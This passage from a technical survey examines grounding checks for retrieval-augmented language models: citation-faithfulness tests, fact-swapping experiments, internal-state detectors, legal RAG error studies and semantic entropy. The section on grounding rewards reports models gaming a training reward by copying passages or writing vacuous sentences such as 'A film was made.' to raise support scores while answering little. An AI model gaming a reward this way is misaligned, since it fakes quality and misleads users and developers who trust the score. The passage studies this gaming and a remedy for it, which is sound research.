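A model may cite an altered passage for reasons unrelated to the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore ran the same test without the planted words and subtracted the result:

effect of planting = share citing the passage with the words − share citing it without them

In the main version, the second term is always zero. Removing the four words restores the original prompt, and because the model uses greedy decoding, it repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage for that sentence. The rates in the table are therefore unchanged.

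The control made a large difference where the researchers planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. When they counted any citation of that passage, anywhere in the new answer, the rate was 100% without the planted words, because they had selected passages that the model already cited, and 79–90% with them. Planting therefore lowered the rate by 10 to 21 percentage points, although the 79–90% alone would suggest widespread post-rationalisation. When they counted only citations attached to the sentence in question, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 points, as expected.

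In a third version, they replaced an uncited passage with one from an unrelated question. They had to measure the control for this version, and models cited the unrelated passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases when it contained no planted words. Wallat and colleagues had no such controls, but this result suggests that the mere presence of an unrelated document explains little of their 12% for random documents.

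### Why rewarding correct answers did not help

Developers increasingly train search models by reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. Khan and Bhuyan tested three such models, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, all trained from the same Qwen model. For Search-R1 and ReSearch, the rate differed from the original model's by −1.6 to +4.3 percentage points across the four datasets, and none of the differences was statistically significant. R-Search had a higher rate than the original on all four, but only the 3.0-point increase on RAGTruth was significant.

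The likely explanation is that the reward depends mainly on whether the final answer matches a reference answer, and not at all on which passage the model cites. A model that answers correctly but cites the wrong passage gets full reward, so the reward doesn't train it to cite the right one.

The study could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, so it may have missed smaller improvements. The models also couldn't run their own searches and were given five fixed passages in an unfamiliar format. Under these conditions, Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model. Faithfulness might differ when the models choose their own evidence.

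### What a moved citation proves

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another possible explanation for their results. After planting, the altered passage contains the words of the claim, so a model told to answer only from the passages might cite it because it is following that instruction. They did not check by hand how often this explanation applies. The planted words also always came at the end of a passage, so a preference for citing late text could contribute.

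A moved citation doesn't show that the answer came from pre-training. In the Heath Ledger example, the model may have taken the answer from the passage about Ledger both times and chosen the wrong citation the second time. The move shows only that the citation was poor evidence of where the answer came from, so 14% can't be read as the share of answers that came from the model's weights.

### Changing the fact and asking again

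Abbas and colleagues test the first of Wallat's conditions, which bears more directly on where the answer came from. They take a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replace it throughout the passages with a false one, and ask the question again. If the new answer contains the false number, the model used the passages. If it still contains the original number, the answer came from pre-training. They discard cases where neither number appears.

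On questions from ASQA, a Wikipedia-based dataset, the share of answers from pre-training ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, to 13.3% for one with 14 billion. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate, 15.7%. In the four larger models, between 89% and 100% of the answers from pre-training carried a citation, about the same share as for answers from the passages, so a citation doesn't show that a model used the passages.

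The measured rates depend heavily on small details of the test. An early version changed the text of each passage but not its title, so a model could still read "2016 Summer Olympics" in a heading above a paragraph that now gave the year as 2029. Correcting this roughly halved the rates. The size of the change also matters. With the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, 4.6% of answers kept the original year when the false one was two to five years away, but 16.3% did when it was 120 to 200 years away. A model may well use a passage that gives a plausible date and reject the same passage when the date is absurd. The test shows which source a model follows when the passage conflicts with its pre-training, and the model may behave differently when the two agree.

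Abbas and colleagues then tested whether an entailment model could identify the answers that came from pre-training. Across six models, its AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.55, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Their explanation is that a model answering from pre-training picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote.

That explanation doesn't fit their own test, however. They had removed the original number from every passage, so no citation could agree with an answer that kept it. A good entailment model should have rejected those answers and accepted the ones that repeated the false number. Theirs didn't, which shows that it failed to detect changed numbers. The explanation does apply to ordinary use, where the passages contain the same number that the language model learned in pre-training. Even a perfect entailment model couldn't then tell whether an answer came from the passages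 or from pre-training, because the passages would support it either way.

In the same experiment, a low entailment score was a poor sign that an answer from the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model came from pre-training. Answers that had followed the passage received an average entailment probability of only 0.21 against the passage they cited, though 96.5% of those passages contained the number in question. Answers from pre-training averaged higher, at 0.33.

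### Answering with and without the passages

A simpler test is to remove the passages and ask again. If the model still answers "1932", it could have produced the original answer from pre-training, but it may have taken it from the passages when it had them. Abbas and colleagues found that their models could give the number without the passages for 33–84% of the answers that came from pre-training and for 10–60% of those that came from the passages.

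Token probabilities give a finer comparison. Suppose the probability of "1932" rises from 0.05 to 0.95 when the passage is added. The passage probably made the difference. If the probability only rises from 0.90 to 0.97, the passage made little difference. Measured at the disputed number, this comparison reached an average AUROC of 0.79, the best of the ten methods that Abbas and colleagues compared. When it was averaged over the whole sentence, the AUROC fell to about 0.7. Probabilities taken only with the passages present were nearly useless, because they were similarly high for both kinds of answer.

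An AUROC of 0.79 is still too low to act on because answers from pre-training were rare, and at best 45% of the flags were correct. The method was also given the number to examine. When it scored every number in the answer instead, its AUROC for the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

A deeper problem is that the contrast measures only what a model could have answered on its own. That Qwen model could give the right number without passages in 220 cases, but it followed the altered passage in 191 of them. Among those 220, the AUROC was only 0.65. When a passage and the weights both support the same answer, either might have been enough to produce it, so the answer may not have a single source.

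### Looking inside the model

Other methods examine a model's internal calculations for signs of what influenced the answer. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang et al., 2024) calculates one score for the use of retrieved text and another for the use of stored knowledge.

The first score is calculated for each attention head, a part of the model that draws information from earlier tokens. It measures how similar the model's internal representation of the token being written is to those of the 10% of retrieved tokens to which the head gives most weight. The second score is calculated for each feed-forward layer, where earlier research locates much of a model's factual knowledge. It measures how much the layer changes which next tokens the model would favour. The doubt score is a weighted sum of the second scores minus a weighted sum of the first.

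On RAGTruth, the better of two versions reached an AUROC of 0.75 for Llama 2 7B, 0.82 for Llama 2 13B and 0.75 for Llama 3 8B. RAGAS, which uses only the texts, scored 0.73, 0.75 and 0.68 in the same comparison. The internal scores therefore add some information, though not much for Llama 2 7B.

The scores measure less than their names suggest. Sun and colleagues call them proxies that may not be exact. They found that the feed-forward layers contributed less when the model had learned the right answer than when it gave an unsupported one, the opposite of what one would expect if the feed-forward score measured the recall of facts. They also found that unsupported answers arise mainly because the model loses information that its attention heads had picked up from the passages. Such an answer has a low grounding score even though the model did take in information from the text.

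In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) calculated the same two scores with a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and trained a classifier on them. On questions about company finances, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.75 both for that model's own answers and for answers written by GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-5, used as a judge, reached 0.77 on the GPT-4.1 mini answers. Calculating the scores took 42 seconds per answer. The labels came from LettuceDetect and two language-model judges rather than from people.

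*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) has an open model read the question and the finished answer twice, once with the passages and once without. For every token in the answer, it subtracts one of the token's two internal representations from the other. Adding the passages should change the representation more coherently if the token is supported. The method also allows for tokens that depend on the passages only through earlier parts of the answer, and a trained classifier turns the result into a score. On RAGTruth's questions, it reached an AUROC of 0.92–0.94 at finding unsupported tokens, against 0.89–0.91 for the best method that read the answer only with the passages present. The advantage mostly disappeared for whole answers.

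| Method | What it tries to detect | Result | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability contrast (Abbas and colleagues) | Answers from pre-training | Average AUROC 0.79 | Token probabilities of the model that wrote the answer |
| ReDeEP (Sun and colleagues) | Unsupported answers | AUROC 0.75–0.82 on RAGTruth | Internal states of the model that wrote the answer |
| InterpDetect (Tan and colleagues) | Unsupported answers | F1 0.75 | Internal states of any suitable open model |
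| CORTEX (Furumai and colleagues) | Unsupported tokens | AUROC 0.92–0.94 on RAGTruth | Internal states of any suitable open model |

CORTEX was trained and tested on human judgements of support, so its higher figures don't mean that it is better at tracing an answer to pre-training. When InterpDetect and CORTEX are applied to another model's answer, they measure how the text affects the model processing it, not what the model that wrote it used. They are best regarded as more elaborate grounding scores.

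### What a low score does justify

A low score is a reason to look for another source before relying on a claim. It doesn't show that the claim is false, since most of the unsupported claims in Fadeeva and colleagues' long answers were probably true. How much a missing source matters depends on the setting. Furumai and colleagues point out that a company's customer-support system may be required to use only approved documents, so an unsupported claim there is a fault even if it is true. In a general assistant, removing every unsupported claim would also remove useful information.

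Michaels and Johnson's judge could not trace nearly half of the two models' claims to the ten documents. For GPT-5.5, about another one in seven claims had support somewhere in the ten documents but not in the ones it cited, so a reader following the citations would not have found that support. Both findings are good reasons to check the answers, wherever the claims came from. To test whether a passage influenced a particular claim, a user can change the fact in the passage to a plausible alternative and ask again. This requires control over the prompt but no access to the model's weights.

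## When does a high grounding score fail to mean a right answer?

A high grounding score means an answer agrees with the retrieved text, so the answer is only as reliable as that text. The text may be false or out of date, concern the wrong person, leave out something the question requires, or contradict another source. An answer can also agree with the text without answering the question.

In 2024, vendors of legal research tools advertised retrieval as a solution to invented cases, and LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free" linked citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 questions to three of these tools and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim or did not apply. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions. Lexis+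 AI was the most accurate, with 65% of its answers correct, compared with 42% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research.

These rates include both unsupported answers, which a grounding check should catch, and answers that faithfully follow an unsuitable source, which would tend to pass the check. About a third of the questions depended on a particular jurisdiction or date, so the tools may do better on routine questions. The tools have also changed since the tests in spring 2024.

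### Sources that are out of date or false

In one trial, Lexis+ AI presented the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as current law. That test comes from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The tool cited a real case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, and relied on its description of *Casey*. An entailment model comparing the answer with *Reynolds* would probably classify the answer as supported. The database's case-status marker didn't reveal the error either, because it correctly showed *Reynolds* in good standing. Magesh and colleagues found this example before they finalized their list of questions, so it isn't counted in the 17–33%.

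Sources can also be wrong. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) looks at questions that the model got wrong even though the passages seemed to contain an answer. In some cases the source disagreed with the answer key, and in others the model had combined the facts badly. Often the researchers couldn't establish the cause.

A false passage can make a model give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise have got right. In the number-swapping test by Abbas and colleagues, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model repeated the false number in 87% of the cases where it could give the right one without passages. All of those answers were wrong even though the passages supported them. This is close to a worst case, because the researchers had changed the number in every passage, and real search results rarely all contain the same error. Training a model to resist its passages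 would be unwise, since one purpose of retrieval is to correct outdated knowledge in the weights.

### The wrong person, place or period

Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure decision by a Judge Brinkema. The search step probably matched the judge's first name to the plaintiff's last name, and the order also uses the word "judge" nine times in about 900 words.

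A claim-by-claim check should catch the false authorship, because nothing in the order supports it. But much of the rest of the answer came from the real case, so a score averaged over all the claims could still be high. Long answers often have high average scores despite containing a false or unsupported claim. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight systems on the EU's data protection law and a national civil code. Depending on the system and the body of law, between 8.3% and 48.3% of answers contained at least one claim that was unsupported or contradicted. One of the better systems, GPT-5 with a keyword search, made about 18 claims per answer on data protection. Only 1.5% of its claims were unsupported or contradicted, which would give an average grounding score of about 0.985, but one answer in five contained at least one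 such claim.

The Wilgarten question also falsely assumes that the judge exists. Das and colleagues found high rates of unsupported or contradicted claims in answers to such questions in a separate set of 142 written by legal experts.

Even a perfect grounding check would miss some wrong answers. Joren and colleagues give the example of two people called Mia, one from New York who plays basketball and one from California who plays volleyball. If a user means the New Yorker but the search returns only the page about the Californian, the answer "Mia plays volleyball" follows from the passage. Comparing the answer with the passage can't reveal the mistake, because it doesn't show which Mia the user meant.

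A rule from one US state may also be stated correctly in both the answer and the passage, yet not apply in the state the user asked about. Magesh and colleagues call an answer that cites an inapplicable source "misgrounded", and acknowledge that computer scientists might call the same answer grounded. Anyone comparing "groundedness" figures from law and computer science has to check which meaning each uses.

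### Relevant passages that don't settle the question

A passage can be on topic without containing enough to answer the question. Joren and colleagues call the retrieved text sufficient if it allows a plausible answer. "Bob's mother was born in New York" is insufficient for a question about Bob's birthplace. Adding that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York makes it sufficient. The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so a passage that gives the wrong birthplace for Bob is also sufficient.

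To measure how common the problem is, Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label whether passages were sufficient to answer the questions paired with them. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult pairs. On MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that require several facts, the passages were insufficient for 55.4% of questions. Leading models of 2024 still correctly answered 35–62% of questions with insufficient passages, partly from pre-training and partly by guessing between a few options. But when they didn't know, they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without passages but only 18.6% with them. Some of that drop is expected, because retrieval is meant to help models answer more questions, but Joren and colleagues suspect that having any passage at all makes a model more willing to answer.

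In principle, a strict grounding check should catch these wrong answers. Passages that entail an answer are sufficient by definition, so insufficient passages can't fully support one. "Bob was born in New York" fails a good entailment test, although it would score well on a check based on word counting or embeddings.

Errors from incomplete lists are harder to catch. Suppose an assistant searches its records of past conversations to find out how many museums a user visited last year. The search finds two of the three relevant conversations, and the assistant answers "two" and names both museums. The passages support each visit. They don't entail the total, because nothing in them rules out a third museum, but few checkers would flag it.

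Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence*, measured how much missing evidence matters for this kind of assistant. They used about 1,500 questions on long conversations, with Claude Opus 4.5 writing the answers. NEMORI, an existing memory system, found all the necessary evidence for only 68.8% of the questions. Accuracy was about 93% on those questions and 81% overall, which implies roughly 54% on the rest. Their own system, which searches again when it classifies the evidence as incomplete, found all the evidence for 92.8% of the questions and raised overall accuracy to 91%. Nearly all of the improvement came on questions where NEMORI's evidence had been incomplete. Li and colleagues did not measure whether the retrieved evidence supported the answers, so a grounding check might have caught some of the wrong ones.

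A sufficiency test needs only the question and the passages, so a system can run it before the model answers. Refusing to answer whenever the test fails would throw away many right answers, given the 35–62% above. Joren and colleagues did better by combining the test with the model's own estimate of its confidence, which raised accuracy by 2–10% on the questions the model answered.

### Conflicting sources

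When sources disagree, a grounding check's result depends on how it combines the passages. Suppose the search for the hard-boiled egg question returns both the food-safety page, which gives one week, and the careless blog, which gives three. The embedding and entailment scores described earlier use only the best-matching passage, so "three weeks" scores high because of the blog. RT4CHART, the claim-by-claim tool, lets one contradiction outweigh any support, so it would flag that answer. But it would also flag "one week", because the blog contradicts it, so it reveals the conflict without showing which source is right.

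The abortion example shows this kind of conflict in real sources. *Reynolds* describes the undue burden test, and the 2022 judgment abolishes it. A checker that compares the answer only with the case it cites will miss the later judgment, even if the database contains it. Resolving the conflict requires knowing that a later Supreme Court ruling overrides an earlier one, which is a fact about the courts rather than about the wording of either text.

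Conflicts between a general rule and an exception may be especially difficult. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the general rule may have appeared far more often in the model's training data, leading the model to follow it even when the search has retrieved the exception. They did not measure this effect. Joren and colleagues count contradictory passages as insufficient, so their 55.4% figure for MuSiQue does not separate conflicting information from missing information.

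### Supported sentences that answer nothing

An answer can also score well by saying very little. If someone asks who wrote a song, almost any passage about the song will support the reply "The song was released." In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) call a sentence vacuous if a checker accepts it given only the question. Of the supported sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself rather than copied from the passages, about 22% were vacuous on ASQA and 39% on ELI5, a set of more open-ended questions.

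These rates come from a model that was not trained to raise its grounding score. Developers now use such scores as a training reward for answers that stay close to their sources. Pham and colleagues examined what a model learns from that reward.

The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that a checker called Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B finds supported. The model was trained with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. It writes eight answers to each question, and training makes every token in the answers with above-average rewards more likely and every token in the others less likely. "Copied text" is the share of an answer's words that fall in runs of at least five words that also appear in the passages. Exact match is the share of the expected short answers that appear somewhere in the model's answer. The results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA are below.

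| Training | Supported sentences | Copied text | Words per answer | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 | 1.7% | 41.8% |

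With plain GRPO, almost every sentence became supported, but the answers contained much less of the expected information. A 14-word answer can include less of that information, especially on ASQA, where a question can have several expected answers. The fall in exact match therefore doesn't mean that the model made more false statements.

### Why the reward encourages copying

A sentence copied from a passage is almost always supported by that passage. In samples from the untrained Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, the checker rejected 4.2% of copied sentences and 15.3% of those the model wrote itself. The difference also appears in human judgments, since RAGTruth's annotators marked errors in 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of the others.

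The reward can therefore rise without any improvement in the sentences the model writes itself:

reward = own + copied share × (copied − own)

"Own" and "copied" are the support rates for the two kinds of sentence, 84.7% and 95.8% in this case. The reward is 86.9% if the model copies a fifth of its sentences and 93.6% if it copies four-fifths.

Copying alone can't account for the whole result, because at these rates an answer made entirely of copied sentences would score 95.8%, and the trained model reached 98.9%. The rest may come from leaving out riskier sentences. A second checker found support for 96% of the few sentences the trained model still wrote itself, up from 83%, but 81% of its answers contained no sentences of its own. The model may have learned to write better-supported sentences, or it may just have kept the easy ones.

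Llama-3.1-8B raised the reward in a different way. It copied hardly anything, and its most frequent sentences after training were "A film was made." and "A song was released." It scored 99.8% for support but 0.5% for exact match.

The obvious corrections mostly limited copying but made the model refuse more questions. Penalising drift from the original model kept copying at its old level, but the model refused more than twice as many questions. With a penalty for copying, it refused nearly two-thirds of them. DPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the better-supported one, also increased copying, even when the two answers in each pair copied about equally. This suggests that training a model to prefer supported answers is enough to bring its wording closer to its sources'.

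Some of this copying happens without any training. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of eight answers, the share of copied text went up for every model and dataset they tested. A developer who uses a grounding score to choose between drafts should expect more copied text too.

Copying is sometimes appropriate. A lawyer may prefer the exact words of a statute, and Pham and colleagues accept that the ordinary reward suits such uses. But a copied sentence is only as reliable as its source, so the problems with sources described above still apply.

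### Crediting only what the model writes

The remedy that Pham and colleagues propose is called Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC). A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

1. Less than half of it consists of words copied from the passages in runs of five or more.
2. The checker doesn't accept it on the basis of the question alone.
3. The checker gives a probability, p, of more than 0.5 that the passages support it.

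A sentence that barely passes the check gets little credit. The credit for a passing sentence is 1 − ln p ÷ ln 0.5, where p is the checker's probability for that sentence. This gives 0.49 when p is 0.7 and 0.85 when p is 0.9.

ASC also changes what training compares. Ordinary GRPO raises or lowers a whole answer at once, so an empty sentence benefits from appearing in a good answer. Pham and colleagues calculated what this would do to sentences from the untrained models. Of the sentences whose probability GRPO would change, it would raise 72% of the copied ones and 59% of the vacuous ones, against 75.5% of the useful ones. ASC instead compares each sentence with all the sentences in the eight answers:

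advantage = (credit − average credit) ÷ standard deviation of the credits

A copied, vacuous or unsupported sentence earns zero credit, so it has the lowest advantage. If any sentence in the group earns credit, training makes the sentences that earned none less likely.

Pham and colleagues tested ASC on four models and five datasets, three of which they had kept out of training. Among the sentences the models wrote themselves, the unsupported share fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported sentences per answer rose by a median of 46%. On ASQA, the share of copied text in Qwen3.5-9B's answers fell from 39% to 29%, and the answers grew from 73 words to 81.

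The absolute error rates are less certain than the improvement. The main judge, Gemma-4-31B, rejected 5% of the sentences that the untrained Qwen model wrote itself on ASQA, while another checker rejected 18%. Part of the gap arises because the researchers counted an error only when Gemma's confidence was near its maximum. But the checkers nearly always agreed on the direction of the change. Human annotators also found an improvement in ELI5 answers from Llama-3.1-8B, where the share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8% after ASC.

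Better support didn't make the answers more correct. For all four models, exact match on ASQA stayed within one point of the untrained model's score. Two language-model judges rated the answers about as good as before. Human annotators preferred the ASC answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the original in 12, and rated the rest as ties.

The largest model had nine billion parameters, and most of the alternative methods had only one training run, so the size of the advantage could change with larger models or repeated runs. The copying test detects only exact wording, so a close paraphrase counts as the model's own sentence. Because ASC gives no credit for declining, the trained models answered most of the questions that the original models had rightly refused for lack of evidence. On 181 such questions, Gemma usually preferred the refusal.

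## How is agreement across repeated samples turned into a score?

Two widely used agreement scores are SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy. SelfCheckGPT, designed for long answers, tests each sentence against the other samples. Semantic entropy, designed for short ones, sorts whole answers into groups by meaning. (Researchers also use repeated answers to choose a final answer, by majority vote over several lines of reasoning.)

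### Testing each sentence against new samples

SelfCheckGPT starts with one answer and draws twenty more from the same prompt. In the version that performed best for Manakul and colleagues, a language model compares every sentence of the first answer with each sample and replies whether the sample supports it:

doubt = samples that don't support the sentence ÷ all samples

If 14 of the 20 samples don't support a sentence, its doubt score is 0.7. An unclear reply counts as half.

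A sample that leaves a fact out counts against the sentence as much as one that contradicts it. If a biography correctly says that a footballer trained as a plumber, but only three of the twenty samples mention it, the sentence gets a doubt score of 0.85. The score therefore depends partly on how often the model mentions a fact.

The other four versions replace the language model with something cheaper:

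- **Entailment:** a small model estimates the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence, and the score is the average.
- **Rarest word:** the program counts how often each word of the sentence occurs across all the samples and scores the sentence by its least frequent word.
- **Questions:** one model writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence. Another answers them from the first answer and then from each sample, and the score reflects how often the two sets of replies differ.
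- **Embeddings:** the program finds the most similar sentence in each sample, averages the similarities and subtracts the result from 1.

Manakul and colleagues tested all five on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, the same WikiBio set that Sinha later used. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages a detector's precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing would score about 0.73 at finding wrong sentences, because that is the share of sentences that are wrong. The last column gives the correlation between each detector's scores for whole passages and the human scores.

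| Method | Finding wrong sentences | Finding right sentences | Correlation for passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.730 | 0.270 | – |
| Embeddings | 0.820 | 0.442 | 0.582 |
| Questions | 0.843 | 0.481 | 0.611 |
| Rarest word | 0.856 | 0.585 | 0.647 |
| Entailment | 0.925 | 0.661 | 0.741 |
| Language model | 0.934 | 0.671 | 0.783 |
| GPT-3's least probable token | 0.875 | 0.505 | 0.578 |

The method in the last row uses only the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to its own tokens, so it needs no extra samples. It was better at finding wrong sentences than three of the five SelfCheckGPT versions. Sampling clearly helped only when a capable model compared the texts. The language-model version also takes a lot of computation, since a passage of eight sentences and twenty samples requires 160 prompts. Manakul and colleagues suggest that the entailment version may be the most practical.

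They also compared agreement directly with grounding by replacing the samples with the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article. With the language model as checker, this barely changed the score for finding wrong sentences (from 0.934 to 0.936), but it raised the correlation for whole passages from 0.783 to 0.859. It also raised the score on a harder task, finding seriously wrong sentences in passages that weren't entirely made up, from 0.532 to 0.653. Agreement was nearly as good as a trusted source when most sentences were wrong, but clearly worse when errors were mixed with facts. Current models make far fewer errors in short biographies than GPT-3 did, so the harder task is probably the better guide to how well SelfCheckGPT would work on their output.

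### Grouping answers by meaning

Entropy is a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Applied directly to a model's answers, it counts every wording as a different answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem with a question about the capital of France. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy is still 0.94, although the model now gives the same city 90% of the time. Combining the two Paris answers into one, with probability 0.9, reduces the entropy to 0.33.

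Semantic entropy makes this correction in three steps:

1. The model answers the question several times, usually ten, at a temperature above zero.
2. An entailment model compares the answers, each joined to the question so that a reply such as "seven days" makes a full statement. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other. The program compares a new answer with only one member of each existing group and starts a new group if none matches.
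3. The program calculates the entropy over the groups, where p is the share of answers in each group and ln is the natural logarithm:

H = −Σ p ln p

Suppose ten samples answer the question about hard-boiled eggs. Six amount to one week, three say three weeks and one says five days. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The entropy H is in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. If all ten answers mean "one week", they form one group with a share of 1, and H is 0 because ln 1 is 0.

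| How ten answers divide into groups | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.69 |
| 6, 3 and 1 | 0.90 |
| Ten different meanings | 2.30 |

Ten samples split evenly between two answers get a lower score than ten split 6, 3 and 1 among three answers, even though the most common answer has only five samples in the even split and six in the other. A rule that flags scores above 0.8 would flag the 6–3–1 split but not the even one.

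The score also applies to the question rather than to any one answer, so a user who receives "five days" gets the same warning as one who receives "one week". H would still be 0.90 if the answer had been "three weeks" in six samples and "one week" in three.

This version, which Farquhar and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy, needs only the text of the answers. Their main version adds up the probabilities the model gave the answers in each group, and they found that the two perform about equally well. The 2023 paper uses a different formula, which averages −ln p over the groups without weighting them by size. For the shares 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, that gives 1.34 instead of 0.90, so a threshold from one paper may be useless with another paper's code.

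Kuhn and colleagues tested the method with OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, where the model answered from what it had learned in pre-training, and 0.77 on CoQA, where the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The number of groups alone reached 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.66 on CoQA.

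On TriviaQA, ten samples contained an average of 3.89 different meanings when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. On CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage, the averages were 1.77 and 1.27. Sharing a passage plausibly makes wrong answers more alike as well as right ones, but the questions also differ, which may explain part of the difference between the datasets.

### The *Nature* study

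Farquhar and colleagues published the best-known test of semantic entropy in *Nature* in June 2024. They used six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered 400 questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and school mathematics. The answers were single sentences, and GPT-3.5 judged whether they entailed each other.

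| Method | How it works | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Entropy over groups of equal meaning | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model sees its sampled answers and some marked examples, then estimates whether its main answer is true | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Entropy over the sampled wordings, without grouping | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the model's internal states and on whether its past answers were right | 0.687 |

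The averages for semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. Semantic and naive entropy used the same samples, so the gap between them shows that the grouping matters.

These results are about answers the models gave from what they learned in pre-training. The researchers left out the passages that come with some of the datasets because the models would otherwise have made too few mistakes to study. The models are several generations old, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the errors of current models vary as much.

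Semantic entropy targets arbitrary errors, not systematic ones, but its AUROC of 0.790 counts both, so Farquhar and colleagues regard that figure as a lower bound on how well it detects arbitrary errors. They also conclude that arbitrary errors must be common, because semantic entropy outperformed embedding regression, which could in principle detect other errors too. That conclusion is less secure, because embedding regression was a simple classifier with 400 training examples per dataset and may have done badly for other reasons.

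Long answers need extra steps, because two biographies of the same person may cover different parts of a life without disagreeing. The researchers split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, into 150 claims. A language model then wrote questions that each claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered every question three times. For each question, the program calculated semantic entropy over the three new answers and the original claim, then averaged the results across that claim's questions.

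This solves SelfCheckGPT's problem with omitted facts, since every new answer addresses the claim. It had a higher AUROC than either P(True) or asking GPT-4 directly whether the claim was likely to be true. But four answers can form only five combinations of group sizes, so each question can produce only five scores: 0, 0.56, 0.69, 1.04 and 1.39.

### Temperature and the number of samples

Changing the sampling temperature changes semantic entropy without changing whether an answer is true. In the first section's example, three tokens had probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent at temperature 1. If each were a complete answer with its own meaning, the entropy would be 0.59 at temperature 0.5, 0.90 at temperature 1 and 1.04 at temperature 2. A threshold chosen at one temperature therefore won't suit another.

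Raising the temperature makes the samples cover more of the answers the model might give, but it also makes more of the samples wrong. Kuhn and colleagues got the best AUROC on TriviaQA at a temperature of 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and found that the details of the sampling made little difference.

A small number of samples makes a model look more certain than it is. If a model gives a second answer 20% of the time, there is an 11% chance that ten samples all miss it, in which case the score is 0. An answer that it gives 5% of the time is missing from 60% of sets of ten. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that the count-based score underestimates the true entropy. Their correction estimates how many meanings the model could produce, including those that haven't appeared in the samples.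 They report that this estimate alone is as good at flagging wrong answers as many scores that are more complicated.

Adding samples has diminishing returns. SelfCheckGPT's scores had a correlation of 0.765 with human passage scores when it used four samples, and 0.783 when it used twenty. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than twenty are often enough. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate, which combines the samples with prior expectations about the entropy. It matches the performance of other estimates with 41% fewer samples on average.

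### Mistakes in grouping

The score can be no better than the entailment judgments behind it. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand and found that their entailment model judged equivalence correctly 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. The model's mistakes can raise or lower the score.

Farquhar and colleagues give an example of a score that is too high. They asked a Llama 2 model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put the two responses in separate groups and flagged the answer. The reference answer was 1998, and naive entropy correctly did not flag the model's answer.

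The opposite mistake is more dangerous because it hides an error. The entailment model that Abbas and colleagues used often failed to detect a changed number. A model like that might put "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1923" in one group. Ten samples divided between the two years would then get a score of 0.

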